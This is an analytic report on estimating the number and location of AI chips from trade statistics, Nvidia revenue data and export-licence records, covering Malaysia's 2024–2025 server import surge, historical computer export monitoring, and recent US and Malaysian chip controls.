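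The United States has a ten-digit customs code just for graphics processors, 8542.31.0040, but it misses most of them. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) found in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* that US imports under this code were far below what Nvidia's production would imply. They think the chips probably arrive already mounted on boards or inside servers, which are recorded under other codes.

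Two countries can also classify the same shipment differently. The next table adds up the Federal Reserve's monthly figures for Taiwan's exports to the United States from January to July 2025.

| Code | US import records | Taiwanese export records |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $27.6bn | $19.1bn |
| 8471.80 | $8.8bn | $32.7bn |
| 8473.30 | $23.0bn | $9.6bn |
| Total | $59.4bn | $61.5bn |

The totals differ by less than 4%, but Taiwan's figure for 8471.80 is nearly four times the US figure. Anyone who compared only one code would wrongly conclude that tens of billions of dollars of hardware was missing. It is safer to add the three codes together before comparing countries.

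### New national codes since 2025

A national code for AI servers would solve much of this problem, but neither the United States nor Taiwan appears to have introduced one. In the United States, a committee creates new ten-digit codes twice a year in response to requests. USITC's *Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2026) lists the requests for spring 2026, and none concerns headings 8471, 8473 or 8542. The nearest change, listed in USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* (2026), is further up the supply chain. It gives silicon wafers for semiconductors and those for solar cells separate codes from July 2026, where they previously shared one. In Taiwan, a 2024 list from the standards bureau, BSMI, shows 8471.50 as an undivided line.

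A duty that the United States imposed on certain semiconductors in January 2026 may help a little. Cargo Systems Messaging Service's *Harmonized System Update (HSU) 2601 and 2602* (2026) added the codes for it. Importers of the affected goods declare the new heading, 9903.79.01, alongside the ordinary code. Published totals for that heading would exclude most unrelated processors, but they would cover only US imports of the goods subject to the duty, not shipments to Malaysia or China.

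### Converting Malaysia's imports into chips

In April 2025 Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing and policy, pointed out a surge in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reported that exports of computer systems were worth $1,873.89 million in March 2025, up from $401.92 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. The figures cover all of heading 8471, because the Taiwanese database doesn't show the narrower codes.

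TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.401 billion for March 2025 and $161 million for March 2024. The article covers April's data, so these may be mislabeled April figures. The rest of this calculation uses the lower value for March 2025.

To turn the value into computing capacity, the analyst divides it by a price per H100-equivalent:

H100e = V / p

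V is the declared value and p is the price of a complete server divided by its capacity in H100e. A B200 chip cost about $33,000 to $42,000 in 2024 and early 2025 and counts as about 2.5 H100e. Based on SemiAnalysis's 2023 prices for H100 servers, a complete server costs about 1.4 times as much as its chips. Applying that ratio to the B200 gives roughly $18,500 to $23,600 per H100e. If we round this range outwards to $18,000 to $25,000, the March exports could have contained at most 75,000 to 104,000 H100e.

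Several things would lower that figure:

- Some of the value was laptops and ordinary servers. If they made up a third of it, the range would fall to 50,000–69,000 H100e.
- Some servers held older chips. An H100 server costs about $34,000 per H100e, so if all of them were H100 servers the total would be about 55,000.
- Switches, cables and cooling equipment built into a rack count towards its declared value but add no computing capacity.
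- A server that goes back to Taiwan for repair and returns to Malaysia enters the export total twice.
- Servers that later left Malaysia are no longer part of its capacity, though they were part of the shipment.

The upper bound of 104,000 H100e also depends on the goods being complete servers. It is reasonable for those, but not for every kind of hardware that the heading covers. Taiwanese exporters seem to make heavy use of 8471.80, the code for baseboards, and Heim singled out that code as showing a pattern consistent with AI chips. A baseboard has no case, ordinary processor or power supply, so its price per H100e is lower. At the price of B200 chips alone, about $13,000 to $17,000 per H100e, the same $1.87 billion would buy 110,000 to 144,000 H100e. If an exporter understated the value, the true number would be even higher.

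Import values can overstate a country's share of Nvidia's revenue because they include memory, cases and other parts that Nvidia may not have sold. TrendForce repeated a calculation that Malaysia's imports in February to April 2025, $5.33 billion, equalled 13% of Nvidia's projected revenue of $43 billion for the quarter. If chips made up the same share of the price as in an H100 server, the proportion would be nearer 9%, even assuming that every imported computer was an AI server.

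### Where the Malaysian servers went

The surge has four common explanations: Malaysia was building data centres, buyers were stockpiling before an American rule took effect, factories were assembling servers for re-export, or smugglers were sending the hardware on to China. All four can be true at once. Data on Malaysian construction helps show how much of the surge new data centres could explain.

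Malaysia had 505 megawatts (MW) of data-centre capacity in 2024, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a report by the regional economic monitoring organisation AMRO. By the end of 2025, the country had between 860 and 1,000 MW. Most of the equipment in Malaysian data centres is imported, so a construction boom should increase server imports.

If the hardware Malaysia imported from Taiwan was all H100 servers, running it would take roughly half of the country's data-center capacity at the end of 2025. The imports were worth $4.88 billion in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, according to TrendForce. That $11.3 billion would have bought about 333,000 H100s. Each draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the building roughly double that, for a total of about 470 MW.

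Half is a high proportion, given that AI work used about 20% of data-centre capacity worldwide in 2025, according to an estimate by the property company JLL reported in Newpages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026*. But Malaysia's share could well be higher than the worldwide figure, since AMRO found that more than half of the data centres in Johor, the state next to Singapore, are large sites built for cloud and AI companies. The servers could therefore have fitted, though any that arrived after April 2025 would need space too. TechNave's *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026* forecasts 2,100 MW of capacity by then.

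The result depends on counting only data centres that are running. Fortune (2025) put Johor's capacity at over 1,500 MW in 2024, while AMRO's table shows 397 MW in operation there that year. AMRO lists another 899 MW as future supply, and Fortune's figure probably includes such projects. An analyst who used Fortune's figure would conclude that Malaysia had plenty of room for the servers, even though many of the buildings didn't exist yet.

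Later reports confirm that at least some of the capacity filled up. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* reports that the property consultancy Knight Frank found only 0.7% of Johor's capacity vacant. Customers had therefore leased the space, but they may not have installed AI chips in it. More direct evidence of AI chips comes from the Malaysian company YTL Power, which opened a site in Johor with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks in October 2025. W.Media's *YTL Power completes Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor* (2025) calls it Malaysia's first Nvidia-powered AI data centre, which is hard to reconcile with reports of Nvidia servers running there in March.

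Stockpiling explains the timing of the spring peak better than construction does. The AI Diffusion Rule, an American regulation that would have limited exports of AI chips to many countries, was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, and April's imports were the highest on record. The Federal Reserve data show a similar rush in China and Hong Kong, whose imports under the three computer codes rose from $8.8 billion in February to $18.7 billion in March and were back to $9.4 billion by July. But Malaysia's imports had first jumped in December 2023, before the Diffusion Rule existed, so stockpiling can't explain the whole rise. The December jump came shortly after the United States tightened its controls on China, which is consistent with diversion, but also at the start of the construction boom.

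Taiwan's exports of all goods to Malaysia grew 89.6% in 2025, according to the bank ING, but an early rush could have produced that growth even if shipments fell afterwards. Checking whether they fell would require monthly figures for the second half of the year.

Mexico is an example of assembly for re-export. Its factories build parts from Taiwan into servers and send nearly all of the servers to the United States. TrendForce reported in *Taiwan's Exports to Mexico Soar 480% in January, Fueled by GPU Demand* (2025) that Taiwan's exports to Mexico reached $2.7 billion in January 2025, 4.8 times the value a year earlier, and that graphics cards were the main item. Over all of 2025, Taiwan's exports to Mexico grew about twice as fast as its exports to Malaysia, so rapid growth alone is poor evidence of smuggling.

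Malaysia has some assembly of this kind. According to AMRO, the foreign companies Wiwynn and Supermicro make complete server racks there. Some of those racks go into Malaysian data centres, so the same imported trays can support both the assembly and the construction explanations. Not every new electronics factory would use imported AI servers. Nikkei's *Malaysia's data center boom* reports that the Taiwanese company FIC chose Johor to make components for optical modules, which doesn't require them.

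There is also direct evidence of diversion, but only for small amounts. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, traced two consignments that a Malaysian logistics firm exported in February and March 2025 and linked the trail to an AI hub in Chengdu. One was labelled as an A100 baseboard and the other as a "GeForce" H100, a product that doesn't exist, since GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards. The second consignment might have contained an H100 or something much cheaper. The two consignments are little help in estimating the total, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e smuggled to China by all routes through 2025.

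Chinese companies could also use the chips without moving them. Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, used Nvidia servers there to build AI models, and planned to take the models home. In such a case the customs record is correct and the chips stay in Malaysia, but a Chinese company uses their capacity.

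New data centres probably account for most of the increase over the two years, with stockpiling adding to the spring peak. The Taiwanese export figures don't usefully narrow the range of possible values for the diverted share, and estimating it requires other records, such as mirror statistics for Malaysia and China.

### The Federal Reserve's series

De Soyres and colleagues at the Federal Reserve built a worldwide series of AI-related imports by adding up customs codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. These codes are closer to the hardware inside data centres than the World Trade Organization's definition of AI-related trade, which covers about 100 product lines, including raw silicon and chip-making machines. The economists left out laptops and the processor code 8542.31 because those would bring in too many unrelated goods. Combining the codes also reduces the problem of countries classifying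 the same product differently.

Imports under the three codes came to $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than in the first half of 2024. The next table adds up the Federal Reserve's monthly data by importer.

| Importer | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $52.1bn | $105.6bn | 103% |
| China and Hong Kong | $37.1bn | $70.9bn | 91% |
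| European Union | $17.5bn | $21.8bn | 25% |
| Mexico | $8.1bn | $17.3bn | 113% |
| All others | $50.5bn | $56.6bn | 12% |
| World | $165.2bn | $272.2bn | 65% |

The growth in imports is a better guide to AI than their total value. Imports under the same codes were $139 billion in the first half of 2022, before the AI boom. If trade in ordinary servers and parts has stayed at about that level, only about half of the 2025 total reflects the boom.

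Converting the whole amount into chips would give far too high a count. At $18,000 to $25,000 per H100e, China and Hong Kong's six-month total of $70.9 billion would buy 2.8 to 3.9 million H100e. Epoch AI attributes only 1.12 million H100e to all Chinese customers up to the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Chinese buyers paid much more per H100e for the H20, which explains some of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from ordinary computer parts, including parts that Chinese factories put into computers for export.

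Waugh (2026) takes a broader approach in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, using a language model to sort the ten-digit US customs codes by their relevance to AI. He found that AI-related goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Their value had grown 73% since 2023, while other imports grew 3%. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Waugh's list of AI-related goods includes electrical, cooling and telecommunications equipment. The list is therefore useful for studying how much the AI boom costs, but an analyst counting chips would have to remove most of it.

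### When the country is misleading

Company accounts and trade statistics can both assign a chip to a country where it never operates. The best-known example is Singapore. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.68 billion of revenue to Singapore based on where it sent the bills, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. That was about 18% of Nvidia's total revenue, which was roughly $131 billion, calculated from the growth rate that NVIDIA (2026) reported a year later. If customers had spent all of the $23.68 billion on H100s for use in Singapore, the chips would have needed around 1,000 to 1,300 MW. Singapore's entire live data-centre capacity is 1,118 MW by Knight Frank's count, and most of it was in use before the chips were sold.

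Nvidia changed its method during the following year and now assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) puts US revenue on that basis at $149.6 billion for the year to January 2026, which is 69% of the total. The US share in the previous year's accounts was 47%, but those accounts used the old method, so an analyst can't read the difference as growth in shipments to the United States. One direct customer brought in 22% of revenue, so Nvidia assigns about $47 billion to the country where that customer has its headquarters. According to Nvidia's annual report, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, the end customer and the shipping location may both be elsewhere.

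Customs data often counts the same hardware more than once. For example, Taiwanese trays for the GB300 rack enter Mexico under customs code 8471.50, and the finished rack leaves for the United States under the same code, so world imports under that code include the trays twice. The American customs agency ruled that the rack's origin for certain duties is still Taiwan, because the assembly in Mexico doesn't turn the trays into a new product. The same rack could therefore appear under Taiwan in a table arranged by origin and under Mexico in one arranged by the last country of shipment.

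Hong Kong has a similar effect on estimates for China. It imported $61.2 billion of processors in 2023, more than any other economy, and sent many of them on. OEC BotMarket suggests treating Hong Kong and mainland China as a single market. That is sensible, but adding their imports together counts a chip twice if it passes through Hong Kong on its way to Shenzhen, so the analyst needs to subtract the trade between them.

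Countries also differ in when they count goods as imports. Countries using the "general trade" system count goods when they enter the territory, including free zones, where companies can store or process goods without paying import duty. Countries using the "special trade" system count goods only when they clear customs into the domestic market. If a server is stored in a free zone and is then shipped abroad, the first system records an import and a re-export, while the second records neither. Both systems are meant to exclude goods that only change ships or planes on the way to another country, so a server in transit through Malaysia should not appear in Malaysia's imports.

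Ordinary chip manufacturing makes diversion harder to spot. Malaysian factories package and test chips made elsewhere, so a chip can cross several borders before anyone uses it. *Taiwan's Surging Export Record Ripples Through Malaysia's Tech Sector* (BusinessToday, 2026) describes Malaysia as a key provider of both ordinary assembly and advanced packaging. According to World Trade Atlas, China recorded $18.3 billion of integrated-circuit imports from Malaysia in 2024, and the United States recorded $9.3 billion. If smugglers had sent 10,000 loose H100s from Malaysia to China that year, at about $30,000 each, the chips would have added less than 2% to the Chinese figure.

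The United Nations doesn't list Taiwan separately, so databases built on its trade statistics may not show Taiwan by name. World Trade Atlas puts Taiwan's trade under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), which accounted for 24% of the world's integrated-circuit exports in 2024. OEC BotMarket uses the same underlying database but labels the entry "Chinese Taipei". For AI servers, it is usually better to use Taiwan's own monthly statistics, which name the destination.

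## How governments have monitored exported computers and chips

Governments that require export licences have more precise data than public trade statistics provide, because customs codes group AI chips with ordinary servers, while a licence lists the product, quantity and buyer. These governments can also follow up with end-use checks. Western governments have kept such records on computers since the Cold War, but most cover only machines above a performance limit, and inspectors have visited only a small share of those machines.

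### CoCom's exception requests

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in January 1950. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter from a 1979 study of East-West trade, describes how the committee sorted industrial goods with military uses into three groups. Members agreed not to sell the first group and to sell the second only in set quantities. They could sell the third freely if they monitored its end use and reported the sales to the committee.

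A company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer needed an exception, which every CoCom member had to approve. These exceptions are the closest thing to a CoCom count of exported computers, but the totals also include every other embargoed product and leave out computers too weak to need an exception. CoCom approved 886 exceptions in 1977, worth $214 million, or an average of about $240,000 each, and 1,035 in 1978, about half of them for American exporters. CoCom also kept its list of embargoed products secret. Outsiders worked out its contents by taking the published American list and removing the items that only the United States controlled.

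In 1984 the members raised the ceiling for computers by 50%, to a "processing data rate" of 48 million. According to *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*, some models of IBM's 4300 family fell under the new ceiling, while Digital Equipment's VAX 11/782 could remain banned. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* reports that Defense Department officials called the number a red line, while Commerce Department officials called it an informal threshold that led to closer scrutiny. The Soviet bloc may therefore have had legally exported computers rated above 48 million.

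Illegal exports are a bigger gap in the record. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not enforce its decisions. Its members assumed that Soviet agencies would try to divert technology, and they relied very little on Soviet cooperation, according to the National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994). ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* argues that governments overlooked most evasions, including the diversion of a VAX computer in 1983. The only case that led to a strong American response involved Japanese and Norwegian companies that supplied restricted machine-tool controls to the Soviet Union, and updated the software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984.

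### Notices and licences in the 1990s

By the mid-1990s, the United States measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers by the risk they posed. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in tier 3, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there. For computers between those limits, exporters themselves decided whether the buyer was civilian.

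In 1997, exporters shipped several computers without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress responded that November with a law requiring exporters to give the Commerce Department ten days' notice before selling a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country. If any reviewing agency objected, the sale needed a licence. The law also required Commerce to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it arrived in a tier 3 country.

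The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published several reports on the results. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), exporters gave notice of 938 sales between February 1998 and March 1999. Reviewers let 828 go ahead, returned 9 notices as incomplete and required licence applications for 101. Commerce approved 16 of those applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked the sales. Counting only the denials would miss most of the sales that the review stopped.

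Some returned applications led to sales that don't appear in the licence data, because the exporter withdrew the application and sold the customer a computer just below 2,000 MTOPS instead. Other customers cancelled their orders, so a notice didn't prove a delivery. Commerce reported that 390 computers were exported to tier 3 countries in the year from November 1997, far fewer than the 828 sales it cleared in the 13 months from February 1998. The periods only partly overlap, but the gap is large enough to show that counting notices as deliveries can overstate the number of computers exported.

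### What the inspections found

In the first year, Commerce completed checks on 104 of the 390 computers.

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| All others | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

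China refused all such checks until June 1998, when it reached an arrangement with Commerce. The arrangement excluded 105 of the computers because exporters had shipped them earlier. It also excluded another 82 that were shipped later without a Chinese end-user certificate, which the arrangement required but American rules did not yet require. Requests for the other three checks were still pending.

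All 104 completed checks were favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. But Commerce had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. It was still investigating, so it didn't include that check among the 104 completed checks.

Commerce found no diverted computers in its 104 checks, which would be strong evidence that few had been diverted if it had chosen the computers at random. If 10 of the 390 had been diverted, a random sample of 104 would have missed all of them only about 4% of the time. But 191 of the computers, nearly half, were in China, where Commerce checked one. If all 10 diverted computers had been there, a single random check would have missed them about 95% of the time.

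Officials doing a check had to record the computer's serial number and location, look for upgrades, and ask who had remote access to it and why. They couldn't tell from a short visit what the computer had run earlier, and GAO concluded that the visits could confirm where a computer was but were limited in what they could establish about its use.

Later checks covered even less of the trade. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) looked at all goods with both civilian and military uses, not only computers. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern and completed 428 checks there, equal to about 6% of the licences. It rated about 350 of the checks (82%) favourable, but in 62 of those nobody had seen the item. In one case in Russia, agents came to inspect thermal cameras, found that all but one were elsewhere, and accepted the company's account. At most about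 290 checks, equal to less than 4% of the licences, were therefore rated favourable after someone had seen the goods.

Commerce chose most of these checks because the technology or destination was sensitive, so their failure rate can't be applied to the licences it didn't check. Hong Kong let American officials check whatever they wanted without notice, while China limited the number of checks each year. Commerce had export-control attachés only in Beijing and Dubai, and was adding three more in Moscow, New Delhi and Hong Kong.

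### How clusters undid the threshold

Processors improved so quickly in the 1990s that ordinary office machines approached the limits meant for supercomputers. The government raised the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 from 7,000 MTOPS to 12,300 in July 1999 and to 28,000 in August 2000. In January 2002 it announced a rise from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The limit had increased 27-fold in six years. A 10,000-MTOPS computer for a Chinese university needed a licence in 1998 but not at the end of 1999. A fall in the number of licences could therefore mean that China was buying fewer powerful computers, or only that the limit had gone up.

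Raising the limit didn't deal with clusters. A buyer could link many ordinary computers through a network and use software to divide a calculation among them. Thirty-five machines of 2,000 MTOPS each have a combined theoretical speed of 70,000, though none would need a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had one of these clusters.

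Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without commercial software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. But they also said that people in China and India had the expertise to build them. An advisory committee examined three alternatives to MTOPS, but none would have accounted for clusters, because each measured one machine at a time. By 2000, adding up licensed computers gave only a lower limit on a country's computing capacity.

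### Russia after 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted chip exports to Russia, but many chips still reached it through third countries, especially China and Hong Kong. Researchers traced them by searching customs records for countries whose chip imports from the West rose at the same time as their exports to Russia. They also bought copies of Russian import declarations from commercial data firms. Unlike published trade totals, these declarations often named the seller and the brand. Russian importers had little reason to hide the purchases, which broke foreign export rules but not Russian law.

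The declarations couldn't show whether a chip was genuine, whether its maker knew about the sale, or who ultimately used it. They are also a poor model for estimating AI capacity, because the main concern with Russia was ordinary chips used in weapons. Many of these chips are cheap, and importing large numbers of them adds almost nothing to a country's ability to train AI models.

### The AI-chip rules of 2022 and 2023

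In October 2022 the United States began to control AI chips based on each chip's performance, regardless of where a buyer planned to install it. Clusters are less of a problem for this kind of rule because anyone building one still has to obtain the restricted chips.

The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so one H100e is about 2,000 × 8, or 16,000 TPP. At 16 bits the H100 is about half as fast, so its TPP is about the same. The limit is 4,800 TPP, so the H20, at about 0.15 H100e or 2,400 TPP, was well below it.

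At first the rules covered a powerful chip only if it also had fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia could sell China the H800, which had slower connections. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection requirement, which brought the H800 under control. It also added a limit on performance density, a measure of a chip's performance relative to its size. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same power, as they could already do with clusters of computers.

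The 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to catch shipments that might continue to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The United Arab Emirates and Vietnam were among them, but Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were not. A company headquartered in China needed a licence wherever it took delivery, but a Malaysian company buying for a Malaysian data centre did not. American licence files therefore contain little about the surge of servers into Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

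The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have filled most of that gap by requiring licences worldwide, with a cap for many countries. It exempted purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, so even this rule would not have covered many mid-sized buyers.

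Licences also don't show how many chips a seller delivered. The United States has allowed sales of the H200 to China case by case, but Nvidia said in late 2026 that it had stopped these sales, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An analyst who added up the approved quantities could count chips that never reached China.

End-use checks remain the main way to find out what happened to chips after delivery, but BIS has few people to do them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as so limited that stopping smuggling has been almost impossible. Checks can also come too late. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smugglers usually import the chips legally through a shell company or distributor in a third country,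 relabel them and ship them to China, after which the shell company disappears. An inspector who arrives later may be able to confirm that the chips are gone, but probably can't find out where they went.

### Malaysia's permits and the American rule of November 2026

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export US-made AI chips or ship them through the country. It doesn't require a licence to import them, and data centres don't have to tell the government who their users are, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

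Permits for departing chips can't provide a national total without a record of the chips that arrived. They also can't reveal smuggling, because smugglers don't apply for permits. If Malaysia issued no permits in a year, that could mean every chip stayed in its data centre or that thousands left under false labels. In December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's customers.

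Since 19 November 2026, an interim BIS rule has required licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which gives the United States its own record of new shipments there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule sets a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved entities.

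In the first five countries, buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the parties to the sale meet a monthly reporting requirement. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what each report must contain, including the product name, its TPP, the quantity, the date, the destination and the companies involved. Officials can multiply each quantity by its TPP, add up the results and divide by 16,000 to get computing capacity in H100e, without guessing prices or removing laptops from the total. The law firms describe these as reports to BIS, not public statistics, so outside analysts may never see the figures. The reports also leave out chips that were already in these countries before the rule.

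The rule also covers remote access. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that it gives, or will give, access to more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 300 of the newer B200s. It doesn't apply to computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

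Data centres that were already providing that much access have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they comply, BIS will have an official record of access that was previously documented mainly in private rental contracts. Current estimates could be missing a large amount of it. In Malaysia, about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to an industry estimate reported by The Straits Times, though that includes ordinary computing as well as AI.

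The remote-access limit has a weakness similar to that of the MTOPS threshold. The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that share computing resources or workloads. A company that rented 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres would have 7,000 chips without exceeding it. Those chips would be inconvenient for one large training run but suitable for serving users. The rule also depends on what suppliers and operators know about their customers, and an intermediary might conceal the real customer, though BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the operators' checks on customers and to treat missing information as a warning sign.

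### Chip registries and location reporting

The United States may soon require chip makers to report more about where their chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version required companies to report diversion but didn't require them to add location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). However, the House committee on China, which supported the bill, said in a release that it required location verification, according to a summary in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

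By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence act, which Congress still had to pass. Eastland reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. Location tracking checks where a chip is, but inventory monitoring could produce little more than the owner's own count.

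One way to track a chip is to measure how quickly it replies to a message. A trusted server at a known location contacts the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur.

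A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is still in the region. A slow reply is ambiguous because either distance or a busy network can cause the delay. A chip that is switched off doesn't reply. Even a reliable location wouldn't show who was renting the chip or how they were using it, which was also the main limitation of the inspections in the 1990s.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. The first objection is weaker now that researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, as Transformer reports. Around the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for American audits. That should help with established cloud companies, but a shell company that buys servers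 through a distributor could choose not to install the software.

Malaysia is planning its own registry, which would require data centres to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to present a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. An analyst at MBSB Research told the newspaper that confidentiality agreements prevent most operators from naming their clients, and that companies which only rent out space and power may not know who uses the chips. He recommended a confidential reporting system, which would help the government but not outside estimators.

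Host governments also complain that the United States expects them to enforce its rules without giving them enough information. Singapore said it received limited information or assistance from American authorities during a 2025 investigation into several companies. Johari said in November that Malaysia had seen no evidence of illegal re-exports and would need shipping manifests before it could act, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. The American curbs could also reduce Malaysia's growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027 in the worst case estimated by the bank CIMB, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

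Johari has said, partly to reassure the industry, that operators will have to declare only chips subject to American export controls. Such a registry would help detect diversion, but it would understate Malaysia's total capacity by leaving out every AI chip below the American limits.

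## Estimating smuggled chips

Smuggling appears differently in each country's records. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys a server from Taiwan, and someone later sends it to China labelled as ordinary components. Nvidia's accounts correctly include the sale, and Taiwan's customs data correctly record an export to Malaysia, but Malaysia's data record an export of components. An analyst who relies on Taiwan's figures will count the server in Malaysia's capacity. The world total is still right, so anyone who adds a smuggled chip to China's total has to subtract it from another country's.

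### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records

Exporters and importers declare the same shipments separately, so the two countries' figures should roughly agree. Comparing these figures, a method called mirror statistics, can reveal goods that one side left out or mislabelled. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Malaysian and Chinese records of the server trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

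Smuggling could produce a gap in this direction because the exporter has more to hide than the importer. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so a Chinese importer has little reason to disguise a server. An exporter in Malaysia risks American penalties and may be breaking a contract with the supplier. Malaysian law was less of a concern for most of the period. In June 2025 the trade ministry said servers with AI chips were not controlled goods, according to The Standard's *Malaysia verifying report of Chinese firm bypassing US tech curbs*. The permit requirement began the next month.

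At the $18,000 to $25,000 per H100e used earlier for Taiwan's exports, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 128,000 to 178,000 H100e. If the servers held H100s, which cost about $34,000 each as part of a server, it would buy only 94,000. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled hardware resells for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If Chinese importers declared what they paid after a twofold markup, the money would have bought only 47,000 H100s. The gap therefore represents roughly 50,000 to 180,000 H100e if all of it was smuggled AI servers.

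### Innocent causes of the gap

Unlike export values, import values usually include freight and insurance. Even if these added 10%, a high estimate for such expensive goods, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become only $0.66 billion in China's records.

Shipping delays explain little more of the gap. A server that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would count only in China's total. But China's imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a one-month delay would account for at most about 5% of the gap, and servers still in transit at the end of 2025 would offset some of that.

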